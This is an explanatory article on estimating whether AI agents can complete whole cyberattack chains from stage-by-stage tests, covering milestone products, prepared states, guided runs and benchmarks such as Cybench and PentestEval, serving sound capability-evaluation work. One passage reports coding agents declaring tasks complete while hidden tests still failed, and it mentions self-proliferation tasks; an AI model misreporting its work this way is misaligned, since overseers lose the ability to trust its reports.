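# Estimating whether an AI agent can complete a full attack chain from tests of its separate steps

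## Why long tasks are tested in parts

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools. It can repeatedly run a command, read the output and choose the next step without human input. Agents now do real computer-security work, and model developers, government institutes and university groups want to know whether one could carry out an entire cyberattack alone.

Security specialists describe an entire attack as an attack chain, a series of stages that each depend on the results of the earlier ones. Frameworks divide the chain differently, but a short version has four stages. Discovery means finding out which machines and services exist. First access means getting into one of them. Movement inside the network means getting from that machine to others, and the final objective is what the attacker wants, such as control of a protected server. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026)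 gives much the same outline for realistic attacks.

The direct way to test whether an agent can complete a full attack chain is to start it at the beginning and count how often it reaches the end without help. Given enough runs, this is also the best way. But evaluators often test the stages one at a time and infer the result for the whole chain. How far that inference holds depends on details that are easy to overlook, starting with exactly what the evaluators measured.

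### The terms, on a harmless task

Suppose a weather station keeps several hundred files in a shared folder, and an agent has to produce a one-page report on last year's rainfall. The agent must find the right file, repair its damaged entries, calculate the monthly averages, and write the report.

Each of these four parts is a *stage*, a part of a longer task that evaluators can check separately. For example, a script can compare the repaired table with a correct copy. A *milestone* is the recorded completion of a stage, such as a log entry showing that the repaired table matched the copy. A *checkpoint* is an intermediate point in the task where evaluators record progress or start a run. A checkpoint that evaluators build themselves, with all earlier stages done, is a *prepared state*. Here that could be a folder containing one correctly repaired file, so the agent only has to calculate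 and write.

*End-to-end success* means completing the whole task from its natural start, with no stage done for the agent. The *conditional success rate* of a stage is how often the agent passes it after passing all earlier stages. Suppose the agent makes 100 full runs. It finds the file in 80 of them, goes on to repair the table in 60, gets the averages right in 15 and finishes the report in 12.

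| Stage | Runs that reach it | Runs that pass it | Conditional success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the file | 100 | 80 | 0.80 |
| Repair the table | 80 | 60 | 0.75 |
| Calculate the averages | 60 | 15 | 0.25 |
| Write the report | 15 | 12 | 0.80 |

End-to-end success is 12 in 100, or 0.12. The agent is good at writing reports, but in the last row only 12 runs in 100 produced one because few runs reached that step. People misread this low number as a weakness in report writing.

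Published work uses these words loosely. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) use "checkpoint" for roughly what the list above calls a milestone. They credit a checkpoint only when the evidence appears in the run itself, for example in a command's output, and this rule is worth copying. An agent gets no credit for merely attempting the repair or announcing that it has finished.

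### Two problems with full runs

An agent that rarely succeeds usually needs many runs to succeed once. Let P be the probability that a run succeeds end to end, and assume that runs are independent and P stays the same. Let E be the average number of runs up to and including the first success. The first run fails with probability 1 − P, and the evaluators then need another E runs on average, so E = 1 + (1 − P)E, which gives E = 1/P. The rainfall agent needs about eight runs on average, and an agent with P = 0.01 needs 100.

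Results vary widely around that average. At P = 0.01, the chance that 100 runs contain no success is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. A single success is also too few to estimate P well. Evaluators would need about 9,900 runs to estimate it with a standard error of one tenth of its value, and they seldom have the time. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), a talk on the work of Britain's AI Security Institute, describes short periods of access to new models before release, when staff must learn as much as they can.

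Pass-or-fail results can contain little information. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark, gave eight models one attempt each at 40 "capture the flag" exercises, contest problems in which the solver has to recover a hidden string. The models succeeded in 31 of the 320 attempts. All eight failed the same 32 exercises, so those results could not distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt, or one model from another. When *Cybench* divided each exercise into smaller questions and gave partial credit, 58.8% of the results were above zero.

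More runs would fix the shortage of successes, but they would help less with the other problem, which is that a failed run does not show which skill the agent lacks. In the rainfall example, the agent never repaired the table in 40 of the 100 runs, so those runs don't show whether it can calculate an average. A count of 88 failures combines them with the 45 runs in which the agent had the repaired table but got the averages wrong.

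Shao and colleagues tested memory with a task in which the agent had to observe a generated value, complete some intermediate actions and then use the value again. Judged by final results, the model Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed bad at reusing what it had seen. But in runs where it received only a neutral control message, it observed the value just 65.5% of the time, so about a third of those runs didn't test memory at all. Shao and colleagues use the word *exposure* for reaching the point where the skill under study can first be used. After exposure, this model usually finished the task. Someone relying on the final score alone would have tried to improve the model's memory and missed its failure to observe the value.

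### Four designs that look alike

Evaluators can test a long task in parts using four main designs, each of which gives a score for every part. These scores measure different things, mostly because a failed stage has different consequences in each design, even though they look interchangeable in a results table.

| Design | In the rainfall task | After a failed stage | What evaluators observe |
|---|---|---|---|
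| Recording milestones during a full run | The agent starts with the whole folder, and a script logs each stage it completes | The agent gets no help, so later stages usually go unseen | Success at each stage in situations the agent reached by itself |
| Starting fresh runs from prepared states | The agent starts with a correctly repaired table | The next stage has its own correct start | Success at a stage after a flawless beginning |
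| Giving hints or subtask questions during a run | Somebody asks which file holds last year's rainfall before the agent goes on | The run continues, often with part of the answer revealed | Success with guidance |
| Testing skills in unrelated tasks | The agent repairs other tables and averages other numbers | There is no later stage | Whether the agent has the skill in some other setting |

Three benchmarks illustrate the first three rows. Their scoring methods are still instructive, but their scores are out of date. Two date from 2024, and the third used GPT-4o, also released in 2024, for its full runs.

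*AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) records the milestones an agent reaches in 33 exercises in penetration testing, an authorised attack on a system to find its weak points. The agent starts each task from the beginning, with no steps completed for it. Afterwards, a language model takes one milestone at a time and searches the log for the step that achieved it, and a person can correct its mistakes. The milestones are deliberately generic because a task may have several correct solutions.

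On the 11 tasks built around real, publicly known vulnerabilities, the unassisted agent found the target every time and completed the next stage, reconnaissance, in 55% of tasks (about six). It identified the right weakness in 83% of those (about five), then failed to set up the exploit correctly in 40% of the remaining cases (about two). It solved one task outright. The rate for the exploitation stage therefore rests on about five runs, and these may be the easier tasks, since the agent was more likely to fail the harder ones at an earlier stage. Milestones from full runs are the most faithful record of what an agent does when left alone, but they provide little data on the later stages of the chain.

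Evaluators can test a later step separately by starting the model from a prepared state. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) divides penetration testing into six stages: collecting information, gathering possible weaknesses, filtering them, deciding which to try next, writing an exploit, and revising it after errors. Fixed tools carry out the first stage. For the others, experts worked through 12 scenarios by hand, and the answer they agreed on for each stage is the input to the next. A model that gathers the wrong weaknesses still receives the correct list for the filtering test, so its errors do not carry over. A prepared state can also be a live network. Ghanem mentions that the institute's test ranges at that time started just after the attacker had gained initial access.

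PentestEval tests a model on each stage of an attack, but several of its stage scores are not success rates. The score for gathering weaknesses measures how much the model's list overlaps with the experts' list, and the score for deciding what to try measures agreement with the experts' priorities. The revision test checks only whether a corrected program runs without syntax errors, and a real attack requires more than that. Multiplying GPT-4o's scores for the four stages from gathering weaknesses to writing the attack program gives about 0.02, yet a pipeline that ran the same model through the stages in order succeeded in 31% of its runs. The results can differ this much because a model can miss most of the experts' list and still find the one weakness the attack needs. Evaluators therefore can't predict the success of a whole chain by multiplying these scores, since that calculation requires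 conditional success rates.

In that pipeline, errors carry over because each stage passes its output to the next. Yang and colleagues used it to measure how much early errors reduce success. Replacing the model's list of weaknesses with the experts' list raised the success rate from 0.31 to 0.50. Adding the filtered list raised it to 0.53, and adding the experts' priorities raised it to 0.67. Each figure comes from 36 runs, three in each scenario, so the difference between 0.50 and 0.53 is a single run and too small to interpret. The rise from 0.31 to 0.67 is large enough to take seriously. Even with all three inputs, a third of the runs failed, although the model only had to write and revise the exploit.

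Results are hardest to interpret when the agent is asked questions during a run, and Cybench is the clearest example. Zhang and colleagues wrote a series of subtask questions for each exercise, with the hidden string as the last answer. The agent gets one submission per question. If it fails, it moves on to the next question and keeps its memory of what it has done. The evaluators can also add context about the earlier questions. Even without that context, the wording of a question may reveal the answer the agent missed. In one run, GPT-4o could not identify the file that contained a certain flaw. The next question named the file, and GPT-4o answered that question and the two after it.

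Zhang and colleagues report three scores, which differ widely for GPT-4o on this exercise. *Unguided performance* is success with no questions, and GPT-4o scored 0. *Subtask-guided performance* counts only the final question in a guided run, and the model scored 1. *Subtask performance* is the share of questions answered in a guided run, and the model scored 0.8, or four out of five. Guided runs allowed five steps per question, or 25 in total for this exercise, while unguided runs allowed 15. Some of the difference between guided and unguided results may therefore come from the extra steps rather than the guidance.

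A model that answers more of the subtask questions does not necessarily finish more tasks. OpenAI's o1-preview answered the highest share of the eight models, 46.8%, but solved 10.0% of the exercises when it worked without the questions as guidance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 43.9% and solved 17.5% of the exercises unguided. Guidance did not help every model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of finished exercises fell to 15.0% when it was given the questions.

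Hints from a person make the same difficulty worse, because a person can adapt. Gioacchini and colleagues also tested an assisted agent, which received its subtasks one at a time from somebody who read its reports and could point out a mistake. It solved 64% of the 33 tasks, against 21% for the agent on its own. Part of that gain may have come from clearing the assisted agent's working notes after each subtask. Ghanem treats such sessions as qualitative information about how close an agent is to a solution, which seems right because the 64% measures the agent and helper together.

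Tests of skills in unrelated tasks require the fewest resources of the four, and most public security benchmarks serve as tests of this kind when somebody uses them to judge a long attack. The classification depends on what is being predicted. Cybench's subtasks are part of the exercises they are meant to explain, but the full exercises are separate from any attack on a company network. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that each exercise typically demonstrates a single, self-contained skill, whereas real intrusions can link several vulnerabilities. Liu and colleagues similarly note that public benchmarks typically do not require an agent to get from external discovery to a foothold and then to other machines. An agent that does well on these benchmarks has shown that it can perform separate steps with the inputs it is given, but it has not yet had to find those inputs or work with the results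 of its own earlier mistakes.

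## Multiplying the success rates of the stages

To finish a four-stage task, an agent must pass each stage in turn, so its chance of finishing is the product of the four conditional success rates. In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this rule to estimate success on tasks that an agent rarely or never completes. Evaluators call this the milestone method. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) describes a simplified form of the method, reports tests of it, and provides most of the evidence about its accuracy.

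The evaluators first choose milestones that they expect every successful run to pass in a fixed order. For each milestone, they start a batch of runs from a state in which the earlier milestones are already complete. That state can come from a reference solution written by a person, which is what Phuong and colleagues used, or from an earlier run in which the agent got that far by itself. The share of the batch that passes is the estimate of the conditional success rate. If p₁ is the success rate for the first stage, p₂ the rate for the second stage after the first, and so on up to the last stage n, the estimate for the whole task is

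P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

For the rainfall agent, this gives 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.12, which is exactly the share of full runs that succeeded. The two numbers must match because all four rates came from the same 100 full runs. The product is 80/100 × 60/80 × 15/60 × 12/15, which cancels to 12/100. Multiplying rates from full runs therefore adds no information. The method becomes useful when evaluators start additional runs at the later stages, for example 100 runs of report writing when the full runs included only 15.

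The formula holds even when the stages are not independent. For example, runs that repair the table may also tend to get the averages right because some copies of the folder are tidier than others. The conditional success rate for averaging already includes this effect, because it counts only runs that repaired the table. However, the starting states must resemble the ones the agent would reach by itself.

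Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, call the predicted rate the *product baseline* and use it to interpret failures on long tasks. If an agent succeeds at each of four independent repairs 80% of the time, it should complete all four about 41% of the time, even if the length of the task doesn't hurt its performance. A success rate near 41% would therefore not be evidence that the agent is especially weak on long tasks.

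They also warn against multiplying averages taken over several tasks. Suppose an agent passes the two stages of one task at rates of 90% and 10%, and the two stages of another at 10% and 90%. It completes each task 9% of the time. But its average rate at each stage is 50%, and multiplying those averages gives 25%. The correct method is to multiply the rates within each task, then average the results.

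A stage with no successes causes another difficulty, because it makes the whole product zero. Phuong and colleagues avoided this with a Bayesian calculation. For each milestone, they first treated every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updated on the runs. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reports that Phuong and colleagues made ten runs per milestone on a set of self-proliferation tasks, such as an agent setting up its own infrastructure. They gave the upper end of a 97.5% interval for the success rate on the whole task, which suits a safety evaluation better than a best guess.

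### Why the product varies less

Multiplying the stage success rates helps because a direct count of rare successes is very noisy. With N full runs, the squared relative standard error of the direct estimate is (1/P − 1)/N, where the relative standard error is the standard error divided by the true value. With N runs at every stage, the squared relative standard error of the product is approximately the sum of (1/pᵢ − 1)/N over the stages. Højmark and colleagues prove that the second figure is never larger than the first.

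Two stages are enough to see why. Write 1/p₁ as 1 + a and 1/p₂ as 1 + b, where a and b are zero or more. The product's figure is (a + b)/N. The direct count's figure is ((1 + a)(1 + b) − 1)/N, which is (a + b + ab)/N. The additional term ab is small when both stages are easy and very large when both are hard. If the agent passes each stage one time in ten, a and b are both 9, and the comparison is 18 against 99. (The formula for the product leaves out a term, ab/N², but this is never larger than the ab/N that the direct count carries.)

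The comparison slightly favors the milestone method, because N runs at each of four stages means four times as many runs, though each is shorter. For the rainfall agent and N = 100, the relative standard error falls from 27% with full runs to 20% with the milestone method. But the milestone method would use 400 stage attempts, while the 100 full runs contained only 255 because most ended early. Dividing 255 attempts equally among the four stages gives an error of about 25%, which is close enough to 27% that evaluators might as well make full runs for an agent that succeeds one time in eight.

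The product's advantage over the direct count grows as success becomes rarer, but it also depends on how the difficulty is spread across the stages. Suppose the rainfall agent got the averages right only 1% of the time and its other success rates stayed the same, making its end-to-end success rate 0.0048. With N = 100, the direct count would have a relative standard error of 144% and the product about 100%, which is still too large to be useful. If the same overall difficulty were spread evenly, with a success rate of about 0.26 at every stage, the product's error would be 33%. A stage with a 1% success rate produces an average of one success in a hundred runs, and adding milestones before or after it does not change that, so evaluators would have to divide the stage itself.

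### The same idea in engineering

Engineers and physicists have estimated rare events this way for decades. *Unbiased Simulation of Rare Events in Continuous Time* (Hodgson, Johansen and Pollock, 2021) traces the idea to a 1951 paper on nuclear shielding by Kahn and Harris, who credited it to John von Neumann. Kahn and Harris wanted to know how often a particle gets through the shielding. Almost none do, so a plain simulation spends nearly all its time on particles that stop early.

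Their solution, now called *multilevel splitting*, sets a series of levels between the starting point and the rare outcome. When a simulated particle reaches a level, the program makes several copies of it, and each continues independently. This leaves enough particles to estimate the chance of getting from each level to the next. Multiplying those chances gives the estimated chance of reaching the rare outcome. Later researchers applied versions of the method to lost data packets in telephone networks and to chains of molecules.

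One version keeps the number of particles fixed by drawing a new batch at random from the survivors at each level, and the same survivor can be drawn more than once. Højmark and colleagues do nearly the same with agents, starting each stage from randomly chosen runs that passed the one before. For simulations, Hodgson and colleagues report a proof that the resulting product is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true probability.

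Højmark and colleagues compare the milestone method most closely with *subset simulation*, which Au and Beck introduced in 2001 to estimate how often structures fail. In *Bayesian subset simulation*, Bect, Li and Vazquez (2016) give an example in which plain simulation needs about 100 million evaluations to estimate a probability of one in a million with a relative standard error of 10%. Subset simulation needs about 29,700, using six steps that each have a conditional probability of 10%. The variance is lowest when all the conditional probabilities are equal, so the algorithm sets its thresholds as it runs to keep them equal.

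Evaluators of agents have much less freedom. They can put a milestone only where the task produces something they can check, and the hardest part may produce nothing they can check until it is finished.

The more important difference is that the levels in multilevel splitting are nested, so a particle cannot reach the last one without crossing all the others. An agent, however, may submit the correct rainfall report without ever having repaired the table. The proof that the product is unbiased does not cover such runs, and only an experiment can show whether they are common.

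### A test on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues built ten tasks in which each part uses the result of the previous one. They say the tasks come mainly from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, although their list marks only four as adapted from it. GPT-4o attempted six of the tasks, and the older GPT-3.5-turbo attempted the other four. The agent had to submit an answer at every milestone so that a program could check its progress.

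The study included 100 full runs of each task and 100 runs for each milestone. Each run at a later milestone began from a randomly chosen successful run at the previous one, with that run's text and remaining message allowance. The agent therefore continued from its own earlier work, including any flaws, rather than from a clean reference solution. This makes the test fairly favourable to the method.

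They then graded the full runs in two ways. Under strict grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the correct value at every milestone, in order, and a correct final answer. Under outcome grading, only the final answer counted. The table's upper limit is the top of the 97.5% interval around the product.

| Task | Milestones | Product | Upper limit | Full runs, strict grading | Full runs, final answer only |
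|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a small program, run it, change it again | 2 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Debug a script and use its output in a calculation | 2 | 0.364 | 0.452 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Time a marathon runner's journey to the Moon | 2 | 0.176 | 0.232 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Generate a number sequence and reuse it in two scripts | 3 | 0.666 | 0.753 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Deduce who gave no present at a gift exchange | 3 | 0.317 | 0.398 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
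| Follow a trail of puzzles through folders | 5 | 0.392 | 0.477 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Analyse a table of food sales | 2 | 0.769 | 0.844 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Calculate a Fibonacci number and reuse it twice | 3 | 0.248 | 0.328 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 2 | 0.556 | 0.649 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Double a number repeatedly | 8 | 0.952 | 0.966 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The method did well under strict grading. The ten products average 0.44 and the ten observed rates average 0.46, and only the first task's observed rate fell outside its interval. This is weak evidence against the method, because that rate of 0.01 reflects a single success in 100 runs. If the true rate were 0.003, the top of the interval, 100 runs would still produce at least one success about 26% of the time.

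When only the final answer counted, the observed rates rose to an average of 0.58, while the products stayed the same. Seven of the ten observed rates were outside their intervals, and the product was too low on all ten tasks. Sampling error could explain two of the seven misses (0.76 against a limit of 0.753, and 0.25 against 0.232), since it is about four percentage points at those rates for 100 full runs. The misses on the folder trail and the freon task are far too large for sampling error to explain.

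Both grades come from the same runs, so the difference between them is the number of successes that did not satisfy every milestone. Across all ten tasks, the agents gave the correct final answer in 582 runs and satisfied every milestone in 461 of them. In the other 121, about one success in five, the agent missed a milestone or passed them in a different order. On the folder trail and the freon task, more than a third of successes were such runs, 33 in each.

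The product estimates only how often the agent succeeds by passing every milestone, so it misses successes by any other route. Nested levels would have prevented this weakness. Suppose the weather station's folder also contains a summary of last year's monthly averages. In 8 of the 100 rainfall runs, the agent fails to repair the damaged table, finds the summary and writes a correct report from it. Its true success rate is 0.20, but the product is still 0.12.

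Some of the missing successes may have followed the expected route, since an agent that works out the right intermediate value but submits it incorrectly also fails strict grading. The totals do not separate these runs from runs that took a different route. The distinction does not matter for estimating end-to-end success, because the product of the stage success rates leaves out both.

More runs do not correct the error. They narrow the interval around the success rate for the prescribed route, so a larger test can make evaluators more confident in an underestimate. In a safety evaluation, underestimating an agent's capability is worse than overestimating it.

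Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks, which favoured the method, and they expect the bias to be worse on complex tasks. They give the example of a large program with several faults, in which a programmer could sensibly start with any fault. Attack chains seem likely to have the same problem. An agent may reach a protected server through a machine the evaluators didn't expect, and they would record a failure if their milestone specified a different machine.

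Broader milestones should help because they exclude fewer routes. "Control of any machine inside the network", for example, allows more routes than control of a particular machine. Gioacchini and colleagues made their milestones generic for a similar reason. But a broad milestone is harder to turn into a single starting state for the next stage, and multiplying success rates helps less when a task has fewer, larger stages.

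### Letting an expert choose the next step

Phuong and colleagues used a second method, *expert best-of-N*, for tasks that an agent could not solve even with milestones. At each step, the model generates N possible completions, and a program sorts them by the probability the model gives to each. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first one that seems to make progress. The agent carries it out, and the process repeats until the task ends.

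The estimate then has to be lowered to account for the expert's help. Choosing the completion at position i multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first completion, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. These weights behave like probabilities in that they add up to 1 over an endless list, because 1/(i(i + 1)) equals 1/i − 1/(i + 1). Phuong and colleagues express the same penalty as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of information, which is one bit for the first completion and about 2.6 for the second.

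The estimate halves at each step even when the expert accepts the first completion. If that happens ten times in a row, the estimated success rate is 1/1,024, however easy the steps were.

Højmark and colleagues explain the error by comparing the method with *importance sampling*, another technique for rare events. It simulates the event under conditions that make it more common, then multiplies each result by a weight, p/q, where p is the result's probability under normal conditions and q is its probability in the simulation. Here p describes the agent alone and q describes the agent with an expert choosing. Suppose 14 of 16 completions would make progress. The agent would take a useful step about 88% of the time without help, so the weight should be close to 0.88, but the method's weight is never above 0.5. The weight can also be too high. If only one completion in 16 is useful and the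 model ranks it first, the weight is still 0.5.

In the tests, the estimates were too low on every task. Højmark and colleagues made three guided runs of each task, with 16 completions at every step. The estimates averaged 0.03, while the observed success rate was 0.58 when only the final answer counted. The researchers left out guided runs that failed, because a success probability of zero corresponds to an infinite number of bits. Including those runs would have lowered the average estimate further.

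The estimates also ranked the tasks in the wrong order. The agent doubled numbers correctly in 96% of its full runs, but expert best-of-N estimated its success rate on this task at 0.004, about what eight first choices in a row would produce. The estimate was higher, at 0.008, for the task of changing a small program twice, which the agent completed only 3% of the time.

A table converting bits to real success rates would not fix this. Højmark and colleagues imagine adding trivial steps to the end of an easy task, such as printing a short message. Each step adds at least one bit but leaves the real success rate almost unchanged. With enough of these steps, the easy task has as many bits as a hard one, so no table could give the right success rate for both. Expert guidance can still reveal behaviour that an agent would rarely show alone, but the resulting number is not a probability of success.

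### Evidence from newer models

Højmark and colleagues suggested that evaluators borrow more from rare-event methods, especially for tasks that do not divide into milestones. Progress has been slow, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still in its infancy. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts a form of multilevel splitting to estimate how often random inputs make a language model favour a particular token (a word or piece of a word). Estimating whether an agent finishes a task with hundreds of actions is a much larger problem.

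No published study appears to have repeated the ten-task test with newer models. When Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues raised the problem of underestimation in October 2026, they still cited the 2024 test as evidence. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o are now far behind the best models, so the bias could be much larger or smaller today. A more capable agent may find more alternative routes, which would increase the bias, but it may also follow instructions about submitting intermediate answers more reliably, which would reduce the bias.

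The closest recent parallel is *Imaging-101* (2026), a benchmark of scientific imaging problems for coding agents. It separately tests whether a model can plan a solution and write the individual functions, then gives an agent the whole task. With Claude-4.6-Opus, the functions failed their separate tests on 44 tasks, but the agent solved 11 of these tasks from start to finish. Three of the 11 also had an incorrect plan. A forecast that required success on both parts would have assigned zero probability to solving any of the 11.

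*Imaging-101* attributes these successes to feedback. During a full run, the agent saw error messages and poor results and could correct its work over several rounds. The forecast is too low here, as it was in the 2024 test, but the cause there was alternative routes, and repeated attempts need a separate model.

Recent cyber benchmarks have suitable tasks but often don't start the agent separately at each stage. *RangeFactory* (2026) presents RangeBench, a set of 1,148 practice networks in which an agent has to reach three objectives in order. The evaluators record one-, two- and three-stage success within the same run. Multiplying the conditional success rates therefore automatically gives the end-to-end rate, as it did for the rainfall agent, and cannot test the milestone method.

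RangeBench shows how much a stage's success rate can depend on test conditions. The best model, Kimi-K3, reached all three objectives in 15.4%, 20.1% or 55.7% of runs, depending on which of three levels of task information it received. Evaluators who measured stages at one level and forecast the whole chain at another could be wrong by a factor of three or more, even before accounting for alternative routes.

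*SWE-Milestone* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the milestone method always underestimates. It found that software agents that must build on their own earlier code do much worse than agents that attempt each milestone independently. Peng and colleagues point out that this is not yet a test of the product, because nobody has multiplied the independent scores along the order in which the milestones depend on each other. Højmark and colleagues started their runs from the agent's own earlier work, whereas starting from a flawless reference solution could make the later stages look easier than they are.

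## Prepared states and the states agents reach themselves

Suppose evaluators give the rainfall agent a correctly repaired table, and the agent gets the monthly averages right in 60 of 100 runs. In the full runs described earlier, it got them right only 25% of the time after repairing the table itself. Evaluators who used 0.60 in the product and kept the other three rates the same would predict an end-to-end success rate of about 0.29, when the true rate is 0.12.

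The multiplication is correct, but 0.60 is the wrong number to use because it measures the agent's success with a table that somebody else repaired. The *transport assumption*, as Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call it, is that an agent succeeds at least as often from prepared states as from states it reaches by itself. The assumption holds here, since 0.60 is above 0.25, and the prediction is too high. If an agent did better from its own states than from prepared ones, the prediction could be too low, which is the more dangerous error in a safety evaluation. Runs from prepared states alone cannot show which case applies.

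### Why a stage can be easier from a prepared state

An agent started at the third stage has a short history, but one that reaches that stage in a full run may have hundreds of commands and outputs in its context, some of which record its own mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) separated the effect of context length from the effect of the mistakes.

They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common English words. On every turn the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. Most models got the first turn right almost every time. But even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group they tested, had made at least one mistake in more than half its runs by turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on.

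To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. After a history without errors, accuracy was still lower than on the first turn, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Much larger models, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect after 100 turns of correct history but still got worse when the history contained errors. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors *self-conditioning*. A prepared state with a clean history removes it, so the stage looks easier than it would be in a real run.

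This effect may matter less today. It disappeared in versions of Qwen3 that reason before they answer, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong, and most agents now use such models. Adding numbers is also very different from real work. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs from three more realistic benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They judged the causes after the runs had failed, so this is much weaker evidence than the experiment.

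There is little evidence from newer models. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) restarted failed attempts at a visual puzzle from the same board, with the same goal and budget. The original failure recurred in 12 of 18 retries when the agent started with an empty history and in 16 of 18 when it kept its earlier history. The retries came from six failures and three models, so the difference could easily be chance. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), which examines small models that repeat failed tool calls, cites earlier work with the same pattern.

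An agent also changes the things it works on, and a fresh conversation does not undo those changes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such changes in *SWE-Residual*, using 198 states in which one coding agent had declared a task complete although hidden tests still failed. Five recent models, including GPT-6-Sol, attempted the same tasks, once from the original state and once from the state the earlier agent had left. The models received the same request both times and no warning that the inherited work was faulty. Starting from the inherited state lowered success by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points on one set of tasks and by 20.6 to 34.9 points on the other.

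On the first set of tasks, the median inherited state already passed 98.4% of the tests. In 58.9% to 88.2% of the failed runs on these tasks, depending on the model, the agent submitted its work with exactly the same tests failing as at the start. It could usually pass those tests when it began from the original state. Li and colleagues chose states they knew were faulty, so the size of the drop does not apply to an ordinary chain of stages. But a milestone check can easily miss a small flaw. If a script compares only the first eleven months of the repaired rainfall table with the correct copy, an agent can pass the repair stage with a wrong figure for December and use it in the averages.

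Prepared states can also give the agent information that it would have to work out for itself in a full run. For example, a folder that contains a single repaired table shows the agent which file matters and suggests what to do next. Such information can help a lot. In *RangeFactory*, the best model's success rate more than tripled when it received more information about the task. Peng and colleagues therefore treat revealing a goal and cleaning up the surroundings as separate changes, and they recommend testing agents both with and without the stage goals.

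The last advantage is a fresh step budget for each stage. If evaluators allow 50 steps for each of four stages, the agent can use 200 steps in total, while a full run might stop after 50. In that full run, an agent that uses 45 steps on the repair has five left for everything else. Giving the full run 200 steps would equalise the totals, but it would also let the agent use steps saved on an easy stage for a hard one. Peng and colleagues suggest reporting both comparisons, one with equal budgets per stage and one with equal totals.

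### Why a full run can do better than predicted

The earlier test on ten tasks showed that agents can succeed by routes that miss a milestone. An agent may also stay on the expected route, make a mistake and correct it. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found errors in 36.9% of successful runs by agents that gather and combine information. Some of those errors may have been harmless, but anyone who treated every error as final would have predicted failure for all these runs. Feedback makes correction easier. In the full runs of *Imaging-101*, for example, agents saw their program's output each time they ran it and could revise the program for up to five rounds.

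An agent that has worked through the earlier stages also knows things that a newly started agent does not. *SWE-Milestone* counted the turns coding agents needed for each part of a long project. During much of the first half, the typical agent needed about 17% fewer turns than when it attempted the same part separately, because it had already explored the code.

Missing history can even cause mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review of work on long tasks, reports that agents restored from a saved point can repeat earlier actions, including payments. An evaluator who starts an agent mid-task without a record of the earlier work may therefore add a difficulty that the full run doesn't have. Prepared states usually seem to make a stage easier, but evaluators can't assume that they will.

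### Three ways to predict the whole

Peng and colleagues propose that evaluators choose how to combine the stage results before looking at any full runs. They describe three baseline predictions to compare with the full runs.

| Baseline | Where the stage runs start | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Product baseline | Checkpoints that fit together on a single path | Every successful run must pass the same stages in the same order |
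| Oracle-scaffolded baseline | Clean states that evaluators choose separately for each stage | The path is fixed, and success from the clean states matches success from the states agents reach |
| Checkpoint simulator | Several possible states at each stage, with an estimated chance of moving from one to another | Paths branch, agents retry or recover, or earlier work changes the odds of later success |

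"Oracle" means a source of correct answers, usually a reference solution. The first two baselines use the same multiplication, so a results table may not show which one the evaluators used. The oracle-scaffolded baseline needs stronger assumptions because its clean states might never occur together in a single run. For example, an agent may repair the rainfall table correctly but save it in a different format. The evaluators' test of the next stage then starts from a state that this agent never reaches.

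A shortened version of the rainfall task shows how the three differ. Suppose the agent already has the right file. In the repair step, it produces a clean table in 50% of runs, produces a table with a small flaw that passes the check in 30%, and fails in the other 20%. It finishes the report 80% of the time from a clean table and 30% of the time from a flawed one.

The oracle-scaffolded baseline starts every later run from a clean table, so it predicts 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. The product baseline can instead start the later runs from a random sample of the agent's own passing tables. Three in eight of those tables have the flaw, so the prediction falls to 0.49. A checkpoint simulator tracks clean and flawed tables separately and also predicts 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.49.

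The simulator becomes necessary when the agent can go back. If the agent notices every failed repair and tries once more with the same chances, another 0.20 × 0.49 of the runs succeed, and the total rises to about 0.59. A product of first-attempt rates leaves out this recovery. However, a simulator needs success rates for every kind of state that matters, and someone has to identify those kinds. Peng and colleagues list methods for estimating branching paths and their uncertainty as future work.

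### The horizon residual

To compare a prediction with the full runs, Peng and colleagues define the *horizon residual* as the natural logarithm of predicted over observed end-to-end success:

Γ = ln(P predicted / P observed)

In their example of four repairs, each with an 80% success rate, the predicted success rate for the whole task is about 41%. If the agent completes the whole task 10% of the time, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41 *nats* (the unit of natural logarithms). The prediction is then about four times the observed rate.

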